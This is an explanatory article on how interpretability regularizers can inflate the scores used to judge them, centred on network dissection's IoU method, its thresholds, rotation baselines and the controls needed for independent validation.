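# When training for interpretability inflates the interpretability scores used to judge it

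## Interpretable units and what it means to understand them

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers examine a network's units, the small computing elements inside it, to see whether each responds to something a person could name, such as a wheel or the colour red. Some also train networks to have clearer units, then score the result for clarity. But the training often optimises nearly the same property that the score measures. A better score may therefore mean that people can understand the network better, or only that the optimisation worked.

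### Units and activation maps

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, so nobody specifies what the hidden units should detect. Researchers call a unit a neuron, a filter or a channel, depending on the kind of network.

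In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called the unit's activation map. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 activation map. If a_u(x, p) is the output of unit u at position p in image x, the activation map of u for x contains the values of a_u(x, p) at all 196 positions. In a photograph of a runway with an airplane on the left, the values for unit 150 tend to be high around the airplane and low over the tarmac and sky. When the map is stretched to the size of the photograph, its high values form a blurry patch over the airplane.

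The network's training labels named scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not airplanes, which photographs of those scenes do not always contain. Unit 150 still detects airplanes in unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet, a separate collection sorted by object, the rule "airplane if the highest value in the map exceeds 23.4" reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

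### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures synthesised to excite this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no shape that cats and cars share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses a stricter definition for language models. It requires that a unit activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that intervening on those activations change the model's behaviour for both. Under this definition, a unit that activates for cats and cars but affects only the answers about cats is not polysemantic.

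Researchers want each unit to have one meaning mostly so that they can read the connections between units. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time. They hoped that researchers might "unfold" such networks after training, or train networks without polysemantic units. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as unsettled whether such training reduces performance, citing one group that found better performance with fewer single-meaning units and another that found the opposite tendency.

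Researchers disagree again about how common polysemantic units are. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the famous vision examples were misreadings. He estimates that roughly 90% of "poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) accept that a unit often fires on unrelated inputs, but find that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) examines how many units one would have to read. Across 23 open models, larger ones need a smaller share of their units for each token (a word or piece of a word) but more units in total, about twenty times as many in the largest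 Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a single concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this choice can affect whether a unit has one meaning or several. Still, if ordinary training already yields many readable units, a method that promises clearer ones must beat a higher baseline than researchers assumed in 2020.

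### How a regularizer changes training

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that the loss function computes by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers. People choose how much each kind of error counts. Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that one may treat mistaking a leopard for a cheetah as a lesser error than mistaking it for an elephant, or treat the two as equal. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

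An interpretability regularizer is an addition to this training that is meant to make the units easier to interpret. In its simplest form it is a second term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability term

The task loss is the ordinary error. The interpretability term is small when the network has a property its designers take as a sign of clarity, such as each activation map being concentrated in one spot. The number λ sets the weight of the interpretability term relative to the task loss. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used a λ of 0.25 for a related regularizer that acts on heatmaps of the image regions behind a decision. With that λ, a change of weights that adds 0.01 to the task loss still lowers the total if it reduces the other term by more than 0.04.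 Gradient descent will therefore reduce accuracy slightly to strengthen the property whenever doing so lowers the total, though accuracy need not fall in the end.

Other regularizers use extra labels or a fixed structure. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, with a layer of concepts between the body of the network and the part that scores possible next words. The labels came from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. All these designs train on a formula or a set of labels, which reflects human understanding only to the extent that the designers guessed correctly which property goes with it.

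### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People call a unit interpretable for different reasons, and a unit can have one of the qualities they mean without the others.

One is concept match, which means the unit's activity lines up with a concept people can name. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a way to score this for image units by measuring how well each unit's response aligns with labelled regions of pictures. They cautioned that interpretable units were so far "just a hint" about how networks organise what they learn.

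Another kind of understanding is predictability, which means that a person who knows the unit's name or description can predict when the unit will fire or what the network will do. Tigges and colleagues tested predictions of firing, using a language model in place of a person. Given a unit's description, the language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. That comparison is easy because few random passages come close to the concept.

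The last is functional role, which means that the unit affects the network's output in the way its name suggests. A unit named "snow" should help the network recognise ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues forced four of the scene classifier's 512 units to output zero, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. They chose the four units that reduced accuracy most when removed individually, and the best-matching labels for these were snow, mountain, house and tree. For Freiesleben, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering the unit removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. Freiesleben finds that many celebrated units meet the first condition only weakly and have no good evidence for the second.

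A unit can have a good concept match without having predictability or a role. Suppose the scene classifier has a unit that responds to any large bright patch, and most large bright patches in the labelled photographs are snow. The unit's overlap with labelled snow is high, so researchers name it "snow". Someone relying on that name would wrongly predict that the unit will fire for a ski slope at dusk and won't fire for a white bedsheet. Suppose also that the weights leading out of the unit are close to zero. Switching it off then doesn't change how the classifier labels any ski resort.

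Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a real language model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they audited descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units of the older GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 units from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores, where activations simulated from the description correlated with the real ones at 0.8 or more. Then they wrote new test sentences. When a sentence contained something the description covered, the unit fired 64% of the time, and when the unit fired, the description covered the text 50% of the time. Descriptions paired with units at random did far worse, so the originals did contain some information about the units, but a reader who relied on them would often be wrong.

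The scores were high because the test material was easy. Each score used ten text excerpts, five with the unit's strongest activations and five drawn at random. For example, a unit might fire only on "2000" but be described as "years 2000 and 2001". The string "2001" is rare in random text, so the excerpts will almost never contain it and the wrong description will get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues tested the units' role in the model's answers using prompts such as "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. They copied a unit's activation from a run with one year into a run with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the units carried the described concepts to the output. This may be due to testing single units as much as to flaws in the descriptions, since a concept spread over many units could survive a change to any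 one of them.

### Circular evaluation and independent validation

Suppose a network trained with an interpretability regularizer gets a higher score for clear units than the same network trained without one. Its concept match, predictability or functional role may have improved, or none of them may have improved beyond what the formula counts.

An evaluation is circular when training would raise its score whether or not the units became easier to understand. A clear example comes from a neighbouring field, which explains single predictions by the importance of each word. One method defines a word's importance as the change in the network's prediction when that word is deleted. One metric for such explanations ranks the words by this same change and checks how closely the ranking matches the one given by the importances. Zhou and Shah (2022) show in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation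 Metrics* that the method therefore gets a perfect score of 1.0. Because the metric compares the same numbers with each other, this score doesn't measure whether the explanation is good.

Zhou and Shah also searched for explanations that maximise a more widely used metric on a classifier of film reviews. Their search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for the best standard method, and the resulting explanations also did well on average on metrics the search hadn't optimised. They checked those other metrics partly because of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. But they varied only the explanations and kept the network fixed. A regularizer changes the network's weights, which leaves more room for a score to rise without the network becoming more interpretable.

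Steerling-8B is a full-scale example of the problem. Madsen and colleagues report that their models predict concepts more accurately with more computing power. Concept-layer models usually train on a loss that rewards agreement with the concept labels, so this accuracy should rise if the optimisation goes well. It is good evidence of concept match, as the labels define it, but little evidence that a person could predict what the model will write.

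Independent validation tests understandability without using the labels, statistics or selection rules that training targeted. Testing on new images is not enough. If the loss rewarded overlap with labelled wheels, measuring that overlap in new photographs rules out memorisation as the explanation for a high score, but it is still the score that training pushed up. Switching units off, or asking people to predict their behaviour, measures something different. Such tests also need a baseline, because interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) documents this problem.

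Even an independent test covers only the property it measures. Akter and colleagues studied a regularizer for a brain tumour classifier that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. Training did not use the outlines that radiologists had drawn around the tumours, so overlap with those outlines is a fair outside check. This overlap improved, with the most highlighted pixel falling inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%. Results were mixed on whether the classifier relied on the highlighted regions. Of three tests that removed or restored parts of the image, one favoured the regularized network, one favoured the ordinary network and one favoured neither. The study covers a single dataset and a single random seed. Akter and colleagues recommend measuring the trained property, the overlap and the model's reliance on the highlighted regions separately,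 and reporting each under its own name.

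## How network dissection scores a unit

Network dissection measures how well a unit matches a concept, but does not test the unit's predictability or functional role. Earlier researchers had asked people to look at the images that most activate a unit and describe what they saw. Bau and colleagues wanted to automate this labelling. Their method compares the image regions where a unit's activation map is high with regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the best-matching concept.

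### From activation maps to a label

The labelled pictures come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had outlined the exact pixels for most of these concepts. Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The average number of pictures per concept ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours.

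To score a unit, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps. Each unit has its own T.
3. Stretch each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values.
4. Keep the pixels where the stretched map reaches T. These are the unit's region in that picture.
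5. For each concept, compare the unit's regions with the labelled regions across the whole dataset.

The comparison in step 5 is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(u, c) = Σ |M_u(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_u(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_u(x) is the region of unit u in picture x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels in x with label c, and the bars count pixels. Both sums run over all pictures before the division, so a unit can't get a high score from a few good pictures. Suppose that in one picture a unit's region and the labelled wheels share 30 pixels and together cover 50. In a second picture, the unit marks nothing, although 40 pixels are labelled as wheel. In a third, it marks 10 pixels where there is no wheel. The IoU is 30 / (50 + 40 + 10) = 0.30, whereas the first picture alone would give 0.60.

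Some of Broden's source collections lack certain kinds of labels, so the sums include only pictures with at least one label from the concept's own category. This makes the score more lenient, because a unit that wrongly marks a "wheel" in a picture with no part labels isn't penalized.

The 0.5% cut-off is strict. In a 14-by-14 activation map, it leaves an average of about one position per picture, though the number varies between pictures. An airplane unit, for example, will have many high values in pictures of airfields and none in most others.

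Bau and colleagues label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten dog detectors count as one.

The quality of a label is limited by the list it comes from. People described one unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, as detecting windows, while the method matched it to a chequered texture. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, lists several ways it can overlook a readable unit. Broden may lack the concept, as it lacks "the corner of a room". The unit may respond to something much narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, which gives it a low IoU with "chair". Several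 units may also represent a concept jointly, which a score for single units can't detect.

### What an IoU of 0.04 amounts to

If two regions have the same size and share a fraction s of their area, their IoU is s / (2 − s). Setting this to 0.04 gives s = 0.077. A unit can therefore count as a "wheel" detector when less than 8% of the area it marks is wheel and it misses more than 92% of the wheel area.

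That applies when the concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks. When the concept covers more, the unit must be much more accurate about the pixels it marks to get the same score. The table below gives the required accuracy for a unit active on 0.5% of pixels, and the IoU it would get by chance.

| Pixels the concept covers | Share of the unit's region that must lie on the concept for IoU 0.04 | Share of the concept the unit then marks | IoU expected by chance |
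|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.0008 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.0025 |
| 2% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 0.0040 |
| 5% | 42.3% | 4.2% | 0.0046 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.0048 |

The last row gives the upper limit on a concept's size. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a unit's region is too small to reach an IoU of 0.04, even if it lies entirely on the concept. This is an approximation, because the cut-off applies to the whole dataset and the IoU only to the pictures with labels of the right category, where a unit may be active on more than 0.5% of pixels. The difference hardly matters for colours, because every picture has colour labels. The eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so the average colour covers about 9%, and at least 74% of a unit's region must lie on a colour of that size for the unit to pass. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot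 have any detectors.

The last column assumes that the unit's region falls on the pictures independently of the concept. If the unit marks a fraction q of the pixels and the concept covers a fraction p, they overlap by chance on a fraction pq, and the expected IoU is roughly pq / (p + q − pq). With q at 0.005 this always stays below 0.005, so the threshold is at least eight times the chance level. But this chance level is for one concept chosen in advance, and the method picks the best match from 1,197 concepts. Activation maps also consist of smooth patches concentrated in a few pictures, so a chance overlap can be much larger than it would be for scattered pixels. The chance level for a best-matching label must therefore be higher than the table suggests, though the formula doesn't give the size of the difference.

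The cut-off also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4%. With cut-offs tighter than 0.5% they found fewer objects, and with looser ones more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit that responded to paintings under the strict cut-off and another that responded to horses both became "brown" under a loose one. This is partly because a unit active on a fraction q of pixels can pass 0.04 only for concepts that cover up to 25 times q, which is about 6% of the pixels at the 0.25% cut-off and all of them at 4%. Zhou and colleagues say they chose the tight cut-off to reveal what is specific about a unit. That is sensible, but it means that "this unit detects horses" describes the unit's very highest activations.

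Freiesleben objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and unexplained. Even in the network with the most unique detectors, a ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass it, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Bau and colleagues had already noted that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That stability supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its name.

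The best units score well above the threshold. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show thirty examples with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293 and a median of about 0.14. Two regions of equal size share a quarter of their area at an IoU of 0.14 and 45% at 0.293. Some of the shortfall from a perfect IoU of 1 must come from stretching the unit's coarse activation grid and comparing it with a detailed outline, which would limit the score of even a unit that responded to its concept every time.

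### Rotation, batch normalization and width

Naming single units makes little sense if random mixtures of units match concepts just as often. An earlier group had concluded that they do in the higher layers of image networks. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces its units with mixtures of them but loses no information.

A layer with two units shows how this works. Let d be the output of a unit that responds to dogs and c the output of one that responds to cars. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new units:

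r₁ = (d + c) / √2 and r₂ = (d − c) / √2

The new unit r₁ responds to both dogs and cars, so it matches neither concept well. Yet the next layer can recover the old outputs exactly, since d = (r₁ + r₂) / √2 and c = (r₁ − r₂) / √2.

Bau and colleagues multiplied the output f(x) of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each of the layer's 256 new units mixed all the old ones. Because Qᵀ undoes Q, g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), where r = Qf(x) is the rotated output and g is the rest of the network. The rotated network therefore classified every picture exactly as before, but it had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number of unique detectors by less.

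Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. To test whether a network can learn from rotated units, they also froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and trained new upper layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

This is good evidence that training tends to align single units with things people can name. It also provides a baseline that the chance formula could not: mixtures not selected for clarity still produce about a fifth as many unique detectors as the real units. A score above 0.04 therefore doesn't by itself show that a unit is specially aligned.

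The experiment also matters for any method meant to make units clearer. Someone given the rotated network could undo the rotation and get about five times as many unique detectors without changing any prediction. The units would be easier to read, but the network would compute the same thing as before. The count therefore describes how a network divides its information among units, and it can't show whether the network reasons in a more understandable way.

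Ordinary training choices change the count too. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but lowered the number of detectors considerably. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rescaling lets the network rotate its units freely while it learns. Training without dropout, which switches off random units at each step, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had similar counts, so these effects are probably not noise.

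Layer width also matters. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. They also removed the fully connected layers at the end of the network and averaged each activation map before the final prediction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

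A wider layer also has more chances to match a concept, and Zhou and colleagues warn that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. ResNet ranked first by this count, but VGG ranked first when they divided the count by the number of units in the layer. They preferred the raw count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers. Someone who has to examine every unit might reasonably prefer the ratio.

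### Testing the labels on channels with a known meaning

Nobody knows the right label for most hidden units, so it is hard to tell when the method has mislabeled one. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, got around this by using channels they had trained to respond to named concepts in PSPNet, a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. They then checked whether IoU would recover the names.

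In the four cases they show, it did not. They compared IoU with their own "mean IoU", which averages the IoU of the two regions with the IoU of everything outside them.

| Concept the channel was trained on | Best two labels by IoU | Best two labels by mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| Lamp shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
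| Foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

All the wrong labels in the middle column score above the usual threshold of 0.04, so it would not have filtered them out. Losch and colleagues attribute the errors to the size of the concepts. "Painted" covers 1,087.5 pixels in an average picture and "hair" only 93.8. A few stray pixels lower the IoU of a small region much more than that of a large one. If a label covers two pixels and the unit marks one of them plus one pixel outside, the IoU is only 1/3.

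The mean IoU figures greatly overstate how well a channel matches a small concept, because the area outside the concept covers almost the whole picture and nearly always matches. A channel that is never active scores close to 0.5 for a rare concept. Mean IoU also ranks "person" above "hair" for the hair channel, which is closer to the right name but still wrong.

The choice of cut-off may explain the "torso" label as much as the formula does. Network dissection keeps a fixed 0.5% of activations, whereas Losch and colleagues search for the cut-off that gives each pair of channel and concept its best score. For "hair" to reach a mean IoU of 0.55, its ordinary IoU at that cut-off must be at least about 0.10, since the IoU for the surroundings can't exceed 1. "Torso" won with only 0.07, so plain IoU might also have favoured "hair" at a better cut-off.

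Losch and colleagues found a clearer failure of the cut-off in another version of PSPNet, where training had pushed the channels towards a pattern with one at 1 and the others at 0 at each location. Network dissection with its default settings identified only 4 of the 25 channels, while their own method identified 20. The cut-off is meant to select the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, but if a channel is on in 3% of locations, the cut-off is 1. No activation exceeds 1, so the channel's region is empty. The handling of ties may explain some of this failure, because the published formula of Bau and colleagues keeps pixels that equal the cut-off.

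The figure of 20 needs some caution because nobody had assigned concepts to these channels, so there were no right answers to check. Searching for the best cut-off for each concept also gives every channel more chances to match one. But the figure of 4 is hard to defend, since an on-off channel marks its region more clearly than an ordinary unit.

Losch and colleagues also replace the single threshold with a range of thresholds. They measure the fraction of channels whose mean IoU exceeds each value from 0.5 to 1 and report the area under that curve, so a layer gets more credit for close matches than for marginal ones. The count of unique detectors gives the same credit for an IoU of 0.05 as for one of 0.25.

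Their results are a reason for caution when comparing a regularized network with an ordinary one. An interpretability regularizer often changes how strongly and how often a unit is active. A fixed cut-off then selects a different part of the unit's behaviour in each network, which alone can make the scores differ.

### Misses and false alarms

Calling a unit a "detector" suggests that one could use it to find the object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this for units that network dissection had labelled "bus". They ran 49 such units from three networks on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. For each unit, they looked at the 100 pictures that activated it most.

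Buses never made up more than 58% of those pictures. IoU was also a poor predictor of that share. In one network, the bus unit with the highest IoU (0.11) had no buses in its top 100, while the unit that reached 58% had an IoU of 0.08. Nearly every bus activated these units to some degree, but so did a large share of other pictures. The best bus unit in a VGG-16 network was activated by 99% of buses and 49% of other pictures.

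These units do carry information about buses. With 300 buses in 100,000 pictures, a random choice of 100 would contain a bus less than a third of the time, while the 100 chosen by the best VGG-16 unit included 53. The test can also be too harsh, because ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a street scene with another label may well contain a bus and still count as a false alarm. IoU measures whether a unit marks the right pixels, not whether it picks out the right pictures. Still, someone who saw the label "bus" on these units and expected them to pick out buses would often be wrong.

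Gale and colleagues show the two kinds of error most clearly with a unit they found by other means, in a layer of AlexNet to which network dissection does not apply. Of the 60 pictures that activated this unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so anyone who looked only at those would call it a butterfly detector. But a cut-off that admits only those 60 pictures misses 95% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the cut-off catches more monarchs but also lets in other pictures. At the cut-off with the best balance between hits and false alarms, over 99% of the pictures above it were not monarchs.

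That last figure is due in large part to how rare monarchs are. There were about 720,000 other pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 7,200 false alarms against at most 1,241 hits. The same arithmetic applies to the VGG-16 airplane unit, which has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. If its error rate is the same on pictures with and without airplanes, it will raise about 144 false alarms in a collection of 1,000 pictures with a single airplane. Balanced accuracy hides this because it gives the few airplane pictures as much total weight as all the others.

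Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector depends partly on how "detector" is defined. One standard they consider requires a unit to have some cut-off that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. An IoU of 0.04 doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Combined labels, labels from a model, and a check on the scores

In 2020 Mu and Andreas proposed compositional explanations, which describe a unit with a combination of concepts, such as "water OR river". They still scored units by IoU against Broden-style pixel labels. The idea suits polysemantic units. If a unit marks exactly the pixels that belong to either of two concepts of equal size, its IoU is 0.5 with each concept and 1 with their union.

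However, the search for a combination includes all the single concepts, so allowing combinations can never lower the best IoU. Joining just two of Broden's concepts with "or" gives about 716,000 candidates, and some will fit by luck. A higher IoU for a longer description is therefore weak evidence that it describes the unit better, unless it also fits the unit on new pictures.

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, needs no hand-made labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to estimate how well a word fits each picture. A word scores highly for a unit if it fits the pictures that activate the unit most, with a deduction if it fits pictures in general. The score is the sum of log c(x) − λ log c̄ over the most activating pictures x, where c(x) is the estimated presence of the concept, c̄ is its average over all pictures, and λ sets the size of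 the deduction. The vocabulary can include any word, so the method avoids the gaps in Broden. However, it scores whole pictures, so it loses information about location, and CLIP's errors affect its scores.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts these scores and others into one framework and checks 18 of them. It notes that the CLIP-Dissect study used versions of this score both to choose descriptions and to evaluate them, which is circular. The CLIP-Dissect study also asked people to judge the descriptions.

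Their checks assume that if a concept describes a unit well, damaging the concept's labels should lower the score. In one test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A score passed if it dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

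In their example, a unit responds to pets. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the dogs and the cat. A score based only on the share of the unit's active pictures that fit a description would give "animal" a perfect 1, the same as "pet". IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, which is the order one would want.

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU, which dropped for 93.6% of units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. The score behind CLIP-Dissect was borderline because its result depended on its settings. In 2017, Bau and colleagues validated their labels by showing people a unit's most activating pictures and asking whether the name fit. This amounts to using the measure that can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which failed the test with extra labels for every unit.

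Oikarinen and colleagues then used units whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to test how reliably each score ranks right descriptions above wrong ones. IoU reached 0.814 and ordinary correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept reached 0.877, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0. They think IoU did worse because it reduces every activation to "on" or "off", which discards information, and because no single cut-off suits all units. Losch and colleagues had already encountered the same problem in a different way.

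This work shows that the IoU formula avoids the most basic errors, but it doesn't show that network dissection's settings are sound. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the cut-off on a small sample of units instead of fixing it at 0.5%, and they had no reason to test the 0.04 threshold. They also advise evaluating a description on different data from the data used to find it. Network dissection picks the label with the highest IoU on Broden and reports that IoU as the unit's score, so the score will tend to be somewhat too high even for a network not trained to be interpretable.

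## How training can raise a score without making units clearer

Network dissection scores a layer using only the activations of its units, regardless of what the rest of the network does with them. Someone can therefore change the score a great deal without changing any predictions, and there are two simple ways to do it.

### Same outputs, different scores

Let h be the outputs of a layer. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums of them, Wh. Now add some units to the layer, with outputs d, and set all the weights leading out of them to zero. The next layer computes

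Wh + 0d = Wh

so the network gives the same output as before for every input. The new units could come from a separate network that someone trained on Broden's labels to mark wheels, lamps and so on. If 100 of them mark concepts that no existing unit matched, the number of unique detectors rises by 100. Nobody understands the classifier any better, because it makes no use of the new units.

The weights don't have to be exactly zero. Network dissection uses the top 0.5% of each unit's own values, so dividing a unit's activations by a million doesn't change its region or its IoU. A unit can therefore score well as a detector even when its activations are too weak to affect any prediction.

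The other construction is the rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet. If the next layer undoes the rotation, every prediction stays the same, yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The task loss depends only on the network's outputs, so where the architecture allows such a rotation, all rotations have the same task loss. With any λ above zero, the rotation with the best interpretability term therefore has the lowest total loss. The designers would see the score rise with no loss of accuracy, although only the axes had changed.

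Most networks do not allow rotation so freely, because each unit applies a fixed function to its own sum, which breaks the symmetry. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation experiment on networks with and without such a function at the layer being rotated. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a normal ResNet-50, made no difference in a ResNet-50 without the function, and increased the number in ConvNeXt. The networks without the function also matched far fewer concepts before rotation. Units may line up with nameable concepts only when something in the architecture distinguishes single units from other directions.

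One can reply that a better set of axes does help a reader. Suppose a unit in the next layer responds to kennels, and its only input is the dog unit, with a weight of 1. After the 45-degree rotation that mixes dogs and cars, the kennel unit has a weight of 0.71 on each of the two mixed units. In a layer of 256 units, a random rotation spreads the single weight over all 256. The network still computes the same thing, but a reader has to make sense of 256 weights instead of one.

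This reply seems right, and researchers can test it on readers. But it means the regularizer should be compared with a stronger baseline. Rotating a layer needs no retraining, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary network whose axes have already been rotated for the best score. The reply also doesn't justify the unused detectors, which give readers more to look at but no information about the predictions.

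### Shared labels and shared statistics

Training and scoring can overlap in five ways that are less obvious than deliberately adding useless units, which few designers would do. Each needs its own control.

Training and scoring overlap most plainly when they use the same labels. Suppose the interpretability term rewards units for covering the labelled regions of 100 Broden concepts, and the designers then score the network on Broden. A high score shows that the optimisation worked. A better test would hold out concepts as well as pictures, by training on 50 of the concepts and counting detectors for the other 50. If detectors for the held-out concepts also become more common, training did more than produce the detectors that the loss rewarded.

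The held-out concepts must be unrelated to the trained ones. For example, if all the labelled wheels are on cars and take up a tenth of the cars' area, a unit that marks exactly the wheels has an IoU of 0.1 with "car", well above the 0.04 threshold. A fall in the held-out count is also hard to interpret, because units that detect trained concepts are not available to detect others. Scoring on a second dataset, labelled by other people, guards against quirks of the first, such as how loosely its annotators drew outlines.

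Zhou and Shah explain that withholding test labels stops a classifier from trivially maximising its accuracy. They call these labels privileged information. Most metrics for explanations contain no such information, so an explanation method can compute the metric and optimise it.

Sometimes the loss and the score reward much the same statistic even though the labels differ. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presents a regularizer that makes a layer's channels less redundant. A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet with this regularizer had more unique detectors at every layer than one trained without it. That count tends to reward variety, which the regularizer also encourages. The overlap is only partial, because the regularizer contains no concept labels and channels could become less alike without matching anything people can name. Still, the higher count is better evidence that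 the channels differ than that each one is clear.

The natural control is a different kind of score. The total number of detectors, or their average IoU, would depend less on variety, and switching units off would test something else. Removing the method's parts one at a time also helps, because a method may add a loss term, widen the layer and change the units' activation function all at once. Widening alone gave AlexNet many more unique detectors. If the score stays high after the designers remove the interpretability term, something else produced the gain.

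### Picking the best match from many

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. According to Méloux and colleagues, this result arose because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

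Network dissection compares each unit with 1,197 concepts. If a meaningless unit had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold for each concept, and these results were independent, it would get at least one label about 70% of the time. Trying several thresholds gives it more chances to match.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises the same worry about the small IoU values that network dissection often reports. Its alternative score is the probability that a unit is more active on a random picture with the concept than on one without it. A useless unit scores 0.5, and a standard test shows whether a score differs significantly from that. However, in a large dataset, a score barely above 0.5 can pass the test. With 10,000 pictures of each kind, 0.51 would be significant at the 5% level.

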